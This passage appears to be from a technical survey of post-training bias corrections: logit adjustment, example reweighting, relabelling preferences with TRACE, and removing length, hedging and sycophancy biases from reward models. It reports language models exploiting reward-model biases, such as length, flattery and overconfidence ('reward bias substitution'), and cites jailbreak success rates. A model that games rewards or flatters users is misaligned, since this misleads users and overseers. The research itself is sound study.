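When the problem is only that one class is rare, a developer can leave the head's weights alone and correct its output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an input x is proportional to P(x | y)·P(y), where P(y) is the class's share of the data. Dividing by P(y) gives the probabilities that would apply if all classes were equally common. In terms of logits z_y and class shares π_y, this becomes

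adjusted logit = z_y − τ ln π_y

with τ = 1 if the model's probabilities are accurate. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, study this correction for neural networks and trace it to earlier statistical work on class imbalance and stratified samples.

Suppose the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the logits are 2.0 for the common class and 1.0 for the rare one. Subtracting the log of each share (ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.1 = −2.303) gives about 2.1 and 3.3. The rare class's probability rises from 27% to 77%, so the prediction changes to the rare class. The correction changes only the constants in the head, so one can compute it once and store it.

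The adjustment can also target unequal class shares. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a more general version that replaces the training shares with the shares expected in use, by subtracting the logarithm of the training share and adding the logarithm of the expected share. In the example, the decision changes only if the rare class will make up more than about 23% of cases. Someone who adjusts for equal classes when the rare class is still at 10% will catch more rare cases but make more errors overall.

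An earlier method by Kang and colleagues, which Menon and colleagues use for comparison, divides each class's logit by the length of its weight vector instead. Dividing by a positive number never changes a logit's sign, so a rare class with a negative logit still ranks below any class with a positive one. The method also relies on common classes having longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues found that this was true after training with gradient descent with momentum, but not with Adam.

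Logit adjustment depends instead on how well the model's probabilities match reality, and neural networks are often overconfident. If overconfidence had tripled the logits in the example to 6.0 and 3.0, the same subtraction would give about 6.1 and 5.3 and would no longer change the decision. Setting τ to 3 would make the subtraction large enough to change it. Menon and colleagues therefore treat τ as a setting to tune on held-out data.

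The class shares may also need correction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a model's effective class shares can differ from the class frequencies in its training data, and estimates the effective shares from the model's predictions. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) provides some evidence of this from ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. A model trained on balanced data gave common classes a lower average probability than their frequency in ImageNet-LT, and rare classes a higher one.

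### Choosing between weights and logit adjustment

One can also make the adjustment in the training loss by adding τ ln π_y to each logit during training and leaving it out afterwards. For a convex problem such as refitting a head, Menon and colleagues expect this to give the same solution as adjusting the logits after training. But in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, Mor and Carmon (2025) show that once the model can separate its training data, the adjusted loss leads to the ordinary maximum-margin boundary, as a weighted loss does. Adjusting the logits after training still works, provided that τ is chosen to suit the size of the trained logits.

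Mor and Carmon also analyse a loss that requires a larger margin for rare examples, which does move the final boundary. With a rare example at 1 and a common one at −1, requiring twice the margin for the rare one would move the boundary to −1/3, and longer training would not undo the shift. In their model, well-tuned logit adjustment does better when the classes are equally easy to recognise or the common ones are easier, while the larger margin may do better in other cases.

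For class imbalance alone, adjusting the constant can also beat the best loss weight. In Stromberg and colleagues' setting, keeping the unweighted head and setting only its constant b to zero gives an error, by their equations, of 4.2% in both classes at δ = 0.2 and 6.5% at δ = 0.35. Both figures are below the worst-class error of every treatment in the earlier table. The two classes have the same spread in this setting, so common examples are as informative as rare ones about the direction of the head's weights, and weighting the rare examples heavily only adds noise. Real features may not be so regular. A head fitted with squared loss also does not produce log-probabilities, so one would have to choose the constant using held-out data rather than the class shares.

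Changing the constant cannot correct reliance on a spurious feature. In the earlier example of bird and background features, the old head gives a waterbird on land a score of −2 and a landbird on water a score of 2. Adding a constant moves both scores by the same amount, so the landbird still scores higher and no threshold classifies both correctly. Correcting both errors requires new feature weights, and therefore a refit in which the rare groups count for more.

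## Reweighting training examples and preference labels

The weights in the previous section applied to whole classes. A developer can also give each training example its own weight, or reverse its label, and then update the network on the changed data. This can help when nobody has labelled the groups, or when the training labels are out of date. Good weights are hard to find without retraining the model once for every example.

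### Training the model twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed an early and simple solution. They train a first model in the standard way for T steps and collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E. They then train a second model from the start to minimise

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where λ is greater than 1. In practice, each example in E appears λ times per epoch and every other example appears once. The first model has to stop early, or E would be almost empty.

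On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. Liu and colleagues needed group labels only on a validation set, to choose λ and T.

The main drawback is the second full training run, which a developer has to repeat for each setting they try. AFR, described earlier, avoids this by refitting only the head. When the whole network has to change, a developer can instead estimate how each example affects the model and then make one short update.

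### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one example counted slightly more. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss, g_h the gradient of the loss on a held-out set, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If one adds ε times the loss of example i to that average, the best parameters move by about −εH⁻¹gᵢ, and the held-out loss changes by about

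−ε g_h·H⁻¹gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply. The dot product of this change with g_h gives the effect on the held-out loss. If g_h·H⁻¹gᵢ is positive, giving the example more weight should lower the held-out loss.

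For example, suppose a model consists of a single number θ, fitted to ten numbers with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is their mean, which is 5 in this example. One of the ten is an outlier, 14, and the held-out value is 3. H is 1, the gradient for the outlier is 5 − 14 = −9, and the held-out gradient is 5 − 3 = 2. Removing the outlier corresponds to ε = −1/10, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.9 and the held-out loss by 1.8. Refitting without the outlier lowers θ by 1, to 4, and the held-out loss by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, although it required no refitting.

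For a head with 2,048 features and a constant, H has about 4.2 million entries and is easy to invert. For a language model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the usual shortcut is to replace it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves only the dot product g_h·gᵢ.

Leaving out the Hessian can change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. Suppose that the training loss has curvature 25 in the first direction and 1 in the second, with g_h = (1, 1) and gᵢ = (5, −1). The dot product is 5 − 1 = 4, so the example looks helpful. Including the Hessian gives 5/25 − 1/1 = −0.8, so the example is harmful. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers often stop training large networks before then.

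The dot product has a better justification if the planned update is short. After one small gradient step of size η with example weights ωᵢ, the held-out loss changes by about

−η Σᵢ ωᵢ (g_h·gᵢ)

This shortcut doesn't use the Hessian. In the two-direction case, a single step on the training example would lower the held-out loss, but training to the minimum with extra weight on that example would raise it. The shortcut is therefore more reliable for predicting the effect of a brief correction than the result of full retraining.

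### Learned weights

Meta-weighting learns the weights during training. In Meta-Weight-Net, one version of this method, a small second network computes each example's weight from its loss. Training alternates between updating the main model on the weighted examples and adjusting the second network to reduce the main model's loss on separate reference data. The method can learn to give high-loss examples more weight if they are rare and informative, or less if they are mislabelled.

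Jafari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Few*, reduced the cost by learning weights for only 1% of the training set. A pretrained network computes features for every image, and the method selects images at a typical distance from the centre of their class. Each remaining image then takes the weight of its nearest neighbour in the selected set. These are the results for an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10:

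| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 31 minutes |
| Meta-weighting on all images | 93.8% | 309 minutes |
| Meta-weighting on 1%, then training on all images | 94.9% | 55 minutes |
| Training on the 1% only | 40.1% | 21 minutes |

Most of the saving comes from the search for weights. The final model still trains from the start on every image, so the whole procedure takes longer than standard training. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. Jafari and colleagues report a second accuracy for standard training, 93.6%, which is half a point lower than the one in the table. It appears beside results that use a different feature network, but standard training does not use that network. With a smaller classifier, meta-weighting on 1% improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

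Learning weights on a small subset seems poorly suited to rare groups. One percent of the Waterbirds training set is 48 images, and a random sample of that size would include a waterbird on land only about half the time. Selecting typical images could make including one even less likely. A waterbird on land might then get its weight from a landbird in similar surroundings.

### Scores from held-out loss

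Another approach asks whether learning the held-out data would make a training example easier to predict. RHO-Loss, a 2022 method, derives this test from Bayes' rule. If D is the data already used, the held-out loss after also training on example (x, y) is

L(held-out | D) + ℓ(y | x; D and held-out) − ℓ(y | x; D)

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the best example is the one with the highest score

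s = ℓ(y | x; D) − ℓ(y | x; D and held-out)

Suppose a useful example has a loss of 2.0 now and would have a loss of 0.8 after the model trained on the held-out set. Its score is the difference, 1.2. A mislabelled example's loss might rise from 3.0 to 3.1, for a score of −0.1, and the loss of an example the model already predicts well might stay at 0.1, for a score of 0. Selecting by current loss alone would favour the mislabelled example.

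RHO-Loss estimates the second term with a separate model trained on the held-out set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, instead put held-out examples in the language model's prompt and measure the loss again. They rely on earlier evidence that examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour in much the same way as training on them. Because the whole held-out set would not fit in a prompt, they use the three examples most similar to the candidate. They then rescale the scores within each training batch:

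ωᵢ = (sᵢ − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)

In the case above, the weights would be 1 for the useful example, 0 for the mislabelled one and 0.08 for the one already learned. Each weight multiplies that example's gradient. The rescaling compares examples only within a batch, so the lowest-scoring example gets a weight of 0 even if the whole batch is good.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, training each for one epoch. They used supervised fine-tuning on model answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no copy of the original model. GPT-4o judged which of two models gave the answer closer to a reference answer. The table gives the range of win rates across the four models, where 50% is a tie.

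| Training | Data | Against no reweighting | Against RHO-Loss | Against one-shot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Alpaca | 71–83% | 49–51% | 57–62% |
| Supervised | Yahoo Answers | 79–85% | 47–54% | 59–67% |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 61–65% | 47–52% | 55–60% |
| DPO | SHP-2 | 70–80% | 48–57% | 54–60% |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | 62–66% | 47–51% | 51–58% |
| SimPO | SHP-2 | 63–94% | 46–51% | 50–56% |

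One-shot scoring does the reverse, putting the candidate in the prompt and measuring the loss on the held-out set. The new method beat one-shot scoring in nearly every comparison but was no better than RHO-Loss, against which its win rate averaged 49.6%. However, it adds less training time than RHO-Loss. For the smaller Llama model on Yahoo Answers, scoring and reweighting added about 1.5%, compared with about 10% for RHO-Loss.

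The large gains over ordinary training should be treated with some caution. On Yahoo Answers, the target topic was sport, and the only training examples about sport were the held-out ones, which made up about 3% of the data. Almost any sensible scoring rule that gives relevant examples more weight should help in that case. Zhang and colleagues also computed the scores only once in these runs, before training began, although the formula allows for updates. Recomputing the scores several times gave win rates of 51% to 53% against computing them once.

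The same experiments provide some indirect evidence that approximate influence scores can be useful in large models. On Yahoo Answers, the prompt-based method won only slightly more than half of its comparisons with LESS and GREATS, two selection methods based on influence functions. These results don't establish that the scores accurately predict the effect of any single example, which one could check only by training with and without it.

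### Relabelling preferences after a policy change

Sometimes the training data was right when people labelled it, but the developer's rules have since changed. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, address this with TRACE, which reuses the old preference pairs instead of collecting new ones. A stronger language model, GPT-4o in their released code, judges whether each answer in a pair complies with the new policy. There are three possible treatments:

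- **Invert** the pair if the preferred answer breaks the new policy and the rejected one complies.
- **Punish** both answers if neither complies.
- **Retain** the pair if the preferred answer still complies.

One of their test policies originally forbade personal attacks, specific medical advice and help with financial crime. The new version asks for sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user requests feedback, and forbids any discussion of alternative medicine. The rule on financial crime stays the same. Three invented pairs show how TRACE would sort the data:

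| Prompt | Preferred under the old policy | Rejected under the old policy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is my poem any good? | Offers only gentle praise | Calls the rhymes lazy and the second verse empty | Invert |
| Can homeopathy cure migraines? | Describes the remedies and suggests seeing a doctor | Recommends a remedy and a dose | Punish |
| How do I fake an invoice? | Refuses | Gives instructions | Retain |

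Reversing every preference that conflicts with the new policy would be a mistake. Reversing the homeopathy pair, for example, would train the model to recommend the dose.

Let d(y) be the logarithm of how much more likely an answer y is under the updated model than under the original. It is 0 for every answer at the start. With y⁺ for the old preferred answer and y⁻ for the old rejected one, the losses are

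invert: −ln σ(β(d(y⁻) − d(y⁺)))
punish: −ln σ(−βd(y⁺)) − ln σ(−βd(y⁻))
retain: KL(original model ‖ updated model)

The first is the DPO loss with the answers swapped. With β = 0.3, as in the example command published with the code, the loss for the poem starts at 0.69. If the blunt answer becomes about 7 times as likely (d = 2) and the gentle one about 20 times less likely (d = −3), the loss falls to 0.20. The loss would also be 0.20 if both answers became less likely, with d = −1 for the blunt one and d = −6 for the gentle one, so inversion does not guarantee that the newly preferred answer becomes more likely.

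For the homeopathy pair, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.40 if both answers become about 150 times less likely (d = −5). This loss doesn't determine which answers replace them, so Sen Sharma and colleagues allow a person or a language model to write a compliant answer, and TRACE trains the model being updated to prefer it to the old one. For the invoice, the loss is zero when the updated model assigns the same probabilities as the original, and it rises as the two models' probabilities diverge.

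TRACE weights each conflicting pair by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient on a small reference batch that represents the new policy. The argument from a single gradient step supports this formula. Sen Sharma and colleagues justify dropping the Hessian by arguing that its diagonal entries dominate, but this is not enough, because those entries can still differ greatly from one another. The 2025 version applied these weights only to the punished pairs. The 2026 version, revised for the machine-learning conference ICML (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026, *TRACE*), also weights inverted pairs and sets negative weights to zero, because minimising a loss with a negative weight would push the model towards the behaviour that the loss is meant to discourage.

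For a punished pair in the reference batch, TRACE takes a compliant answer at random from the whole dataset, so the "better" answer usually belongs to a different prompt. The resulting gradient may partly favour irrelevant answers.

### How well TRACE works

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 20,000 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and a synthetic dataset. They compared it with U2A, which only suppresses unwanted answers, and with DPO-Gold, ordinary DPO training on a full set of relabelled pairs. The capability scores below are for PKU-SafeRLHF.

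| Measure | Original model | DPO-Gold | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new policy | – | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| Successful attacks, request hidden in fiction | – | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Successful attacks, refusals forbidden | – | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.6% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 81.4% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
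| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.4% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 69.9% |

On policy agreement, TRACE closes 80% of the gap between U2A and DPO-Gold. But when attackers wrap a harmful request in a story, it fails more than twice as often as DPO-Gold and slightly more often than U2A. The new behaviour evidently does not extend as reliably to unusual prompts. Human annotators preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF, and DPO-Gold to TRACE in 68.2%. (The project's web page wrongly presents the 81.8% as the share of the gap closed.)

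The policy-agreement scores have another limitation, since GPT-4o both sorts the training pairs and grades the final answers. If GPT-4o misinterprets part of the new policy, the trained model can learn the same mistake and still score well. The labels for DPO-Gold also came from GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show how TRACE would compare with training on new human labels.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared TRACE with a "naive" DPO run that used the same judge. With 20,000 pairs, agreement for Llama was 52.2% with naive DPO and 70.7% with TRACE. With only 5,000 pairs, TRACE reached 55.9%. DPO-Gold's much higher score suggests that the size of TRACE's advantage depends heavily on how the DPO baseline uses the judge's labels.

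Removing parts of the method from the Llama run helps show which parts produce the gain. Agreement fell from 70.7% to 58.1% when the method penalized every pair instead of sorting them, and to 62.8% when all conflicting pairs had equal weight. Sorting therefore matters most, but the rough influence estimates also help. Without the retain loss, agreement rose slightly, to 71.5%, but the MMLU score fell from 70.2% to 64.1%.

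### Wrong labels

Like AFR, Just Train Twice gives mislabelled examples extra weight. The second model sees each one in the error set λ times per epoch.

Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. Held-out-loss scores should be less affected by wrong labels than error-based weights are, because learning good examples does not make a wrong answer easier to predict. In one test, Zhang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the worked solutions in a set of school mathematics problems, and reweighting brought the model close to the accuracy of one trained on the original solutions. The held-out set was clean, however, and a noisy or unrepresentative one would give misleading scores.

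In TRACE, errors arise when the judge sorts pairs wrongly. Sen Sharma and colleagues flipped some of its decisions deliberately and measured policy agreement again:

| Flipped decisions | DPO-Gold | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

TRACE loses less than DPO-Gold, perhaps because the gradient of a wrongly sorted pair tends to oppose the reference gradient, so the pair gets little or no weight. This works only if the reference batch is mostly correct, and TRACE draws that batch from the same sorted data. Random flips are also easier to tolerate than a judge that consistently misapplies one rule, because consistent errors would point the reference gradient in the wrong direction too.

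### Behaviour missing from the data

Every method in this section changes the model by adding up gradients from existing examples in different proportions. If no example shows the wanted behaviour, there is nothing to give more weight. A training set in which every waterbird is on water offers no waterbird on land to find, however well a method estimates influence. (With a very large model and long training, weights can lose their effect even when suitable examples exist.)

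Policy changes can easily create such gaps. Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote a new policy for PKU-SafeRLHF that requires answers to acknowledge uncertainty, consider different cultures, offer constructive alternatives and point to sources where relevant. Answers written before those rules existed may rarely meet all of them. When neither answer in a pair meets them all, TRACE can only make both less likely, unless someone supplies a better answer.

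In the 2025 experiments, a language model wrote these corrective answers, and nobody checked them. The example responses published with that version recommend sources and mention cultural differences, but some of this behaviour may have come from the newly written answers rather than from reinterpreting the old data. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that correcting only the punished pairs takes far less work than relabelling everything. The saving is smaller when a new policy requires something the old answers rarely contain, because more pairs then need a new answer.

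## Correcting a reward model after training

TRACE corrects a language model by reinterpreting its preference data. A developer can also correct the reward model that scores the answers. Two methods for doing so leave the reward model's encoder unchanged and need no new preference labels.

### How a flaw spreads

The language model that best trades expected reward against drift from its starting point gives answer y to prompt x with probability

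π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty on drift. If the reward model gives long answers an undeserved bonus of 1 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that started with 20% long answers would end with 65%, even if the long and short ones were equally good.

The reward model pushes any language model trained on it in the same direction, and it has the same effect on any procedure that uses its rewards to pick the best of several answers or to filter training data. Correcting the reward model therefore improves all its later uses, but language models already trained on the flawed rewards won't change until they are trained again.

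Length is the best-known example. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models write much longer answers after this kind of training without improving the content. It also cites Singhal and colleagues (2023), who found that a reward based on length alone reproduces most of the improvement from real reward models.

### Subtracting the part that length explains

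Huang and colleagues assume that a reward is the sum of a quality term q and a bias that depends only on the answer's length c:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(c)

They estimate b from answers that the reward model has already scored. For each length, local regression takes a fixed fraction of the answers with the most similar lengths, gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line to their rewards. The line's value at that length is the estimate r̂(c). The method then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected difference between two answers is

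r₁ − r₂ − (r̂(c₁) − r̂(c₂))

Suppose answers of about 2,000 characters have an average reward of 3.0 and answers of about 500 characters average 1.8. A long answer with a reward of 3.2 beats a short one with 2.3 by 0.9. The correction subtracts the 1.2 difference between the averages for the two lengths, so the short answer then wins by 0.3.

The calculation requires no labels, and correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. But it assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers really are better for some set of prompts, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes it too.

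Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining it with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Regression alone reduced accuracy for five models, by at most about one point.

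They also used the corrected rewards to choose preference pairs for DPO training. They evaluated the trained models by their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, after a statistical adjustment for length. Compared with the original rewards, the corrected rewards raised the win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. The fixed penalty achieves much of this gain without regression. In one Llama run, the win rate was 41.0% with the original rewards, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with regression.

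The same method can correct for any feature that can be counted, and Huang and colleagues also applied it to headings, lists and bold text. A bias against hedged answers is harder to express as a count.

### Removing a direction from the last hidden state

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, find the bias in the reward model's activations instead. They collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted property, such as a long and a short correct answer to the same question. For each answer, they record the last hidden state h, which is the encoder's output at the final token and the input to the reward head. If m⁺ is the average of h over answers with the property and m⁻ the average over answers without it, the bias direction is

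p = (m⁺ − m⁻)/‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

and the correction, known as null-space projection, replaces h with

h − (p·h)p

This removes the part of h that lies along p. As with the projection in an image classifier described earlier, a linear head can absorb the change:

w·(h − (p·h)p) + b = w·h − (p·h)(p·w) + b = (w − (p·w)p)·h + b

Removing a unit direction p from a reward model's head with weights w gives the new weights w − (p·w)p. Of all the heads that give no weight to p, this one is closest to the original. The method refits the final layer in closed form, so it needs no optimiser or preference labels. Removing several directions means making them perpendicular to each other, then subtracting the head's component along each.

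Suppose the first of two features measures length and the second measures correctness, with w = (0.5, 1) and p = (1, 0). Then p·w = 0.5, and the new weights are (0.5, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).

| Answer | Features | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | (4, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Short and right | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 2 |

The correction lowers the wrong answer's score from 3 to 1 and the right answer's from 2.5 to 2, so the right answer now scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the predicted probability that people prefer the right answer from 38% to 73%.

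### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also based on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. All except the DeBERTa model were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

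For the length test, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of several school mathematics problems. It then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
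|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. Once corrected, it does no better than chance on either kind of solution, so its original 83.7% came almost entirely from length.

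The newer models over-penalise length. Making the correct solution verbose reduced their accuracy by 8 to 25 points, which Fein and colleagues attribute to efforts by the developers to remove the older bias from the training data. The correction closed most of the gap for three of these models, but its effect on the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant. (A padded solution may also be worse in other ways, but it should still rank above a wrong one.)

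This over-penalty does not occur with every kind of answer. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' rewards still rise with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), and the correction slightly increased these correlations. DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

To measure the bias against hedging, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer and compared it with a direct wrong answer. The hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the correction, the average change was close to zero. The corrected models also distinguished better between justified and unjustified confidence. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one nearly every time. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time for questions it otherwise ranked correctly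 and 34% for the rest.

Removing a direction completely sometimes removes too much. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured the correlation between the rating that received the highest reward and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. They multiplied the subtracted part of h by a strength α, so that α = 1 removes it completely. For the Qwen3 8B model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1 but stayed at 0.35 at α = 0.5. That model's confidence direction evidently carried useful information as well as bias.

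A linear correction reduced position bias, a preference for answers at a certain place in a list, in DeBERTa but not in the Llama-based Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, while Skywork's was 7.6 before and 7.7 after. These results only partly support Fein and colleagues, who also count position bias among the biases that a linear correction works on.

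### Biases that resist linear correction

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, was harder to remove. It led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update in 2025. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers each reward model already ranked correctly and added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models gave the higher reward to the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases.

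Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in many cases, but it also made the reward models disregard correct suggestions more often. On one collection of reasoning tasks, the Qwen3 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The Allen Institute model got worse on both measures for mathematics. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

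This can happen in the two-feature example if the answers used to find the length direction also differ in correctness, so that p is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The new weights are (−0.3, 0.4). A long correct answer with features (4, 2) scores −0.4, while a short wrong answer with features (1, 1) scores 0.1. The original head ranked them correctly, with scores of 4 and 1.5. Agreement with the user is also correlated with correctness, because users' suggestions are often right.

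The other resistant bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. For each answer, Fein and colleagues measured how probable it was under one language model compared with a panel of others. These relative probabilities correlated weakly with the rewards, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.37 for individual pairs of reward model and language model. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content to remove using a single direction.

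The evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. In a separate test, they trained a linear classifier to detect each bias in the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For style, AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, so one direction accounted for most of what a linear classifier could detect. For length, which they consider easy to correct, the new classifier still reached an AUC of 0.77 on the smallest Skywork model.

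### Effects on overall accuracy

A correction could remove a bias and still make the reward model worse at recognising good answers. Fein and colleagues checked for this on RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. Average accuracy over the five models was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with the corrections combined. Statistical tests ruled out an average loss of 5 points or more for each correction. This margin is lenient, since only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard, but each model's measured loss was below 2.5 points.

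Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between the rewards for good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect on training as multiplying β by four, so a language model trained on the corrected rewards would stay closer to its starting point unless the developer adjusted β.

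Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On mathematics problems, the length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came entirely from DeBERTa. For AlpacaEval, they derived a new direction from answers to similar prompts, and the corrected rewards led to better choices for four of the five models. For the fifth, the Allen Institute model, choices made with the corrected rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% against those made with the original rewards, where 50% would be a tie.

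The calibration by Huang and colleagues did less well in these tests. On AlpacaEval, it nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward across all prompts combined, but the average strength of the correlation within each prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, possibly because some prompts call for longer answers and those answers also tend to receive higher rewards. A curve fitted to all prompts together attributes this difference to length, so subtracting it penalises the longer of two answers to the same prompt too heavily.

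### Reward bias substitution

The main objection to all these corrections is that training may exploit another bias instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this reward bias substitution. The objection also applies to the method in the study of the five reward models, which Lamparth and Fein also led.

Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward was its score from the Llama-based Skywork model, minus λ for every 100 tokens. The training runs used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

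| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both problems.

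Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already favour confident answers. The rise in confidence fits this explanation. The experiment does not show how much of the fall in accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from having fewer words to work out an answer.

It also tested a fixed penalty, which is cruder than local regression or null-space projection. The Skywork model was among those that already over-penalised verbose solutions, so a further penalty was a poor choice. The result shows that substitution can happen in ordinary training, but not how often a well-chosen correction would cause it.

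### Why a fixed test set can't reveal it

Test scores are based on the rewards for existing answers, but the effect of a correction depends on the answers that a language model learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with the same test scores, can succeed with one starting model and fail with another.

Their proof uses three features: a targeted bias, another bias and true quality. Call the first two length and confidence. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the test set, the features are unrelated. In the starting model's answers, each feature has a normal distribution with variance 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. By the formula at the start of this section, removing length from the reward changes the trained model's averages by

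length: −1/β
confidence: −ρ_c/β
quality: −ρ_q/β

where ρ_c and ρ_q are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. With β = 1, four starting models give four different outcomes:

| ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
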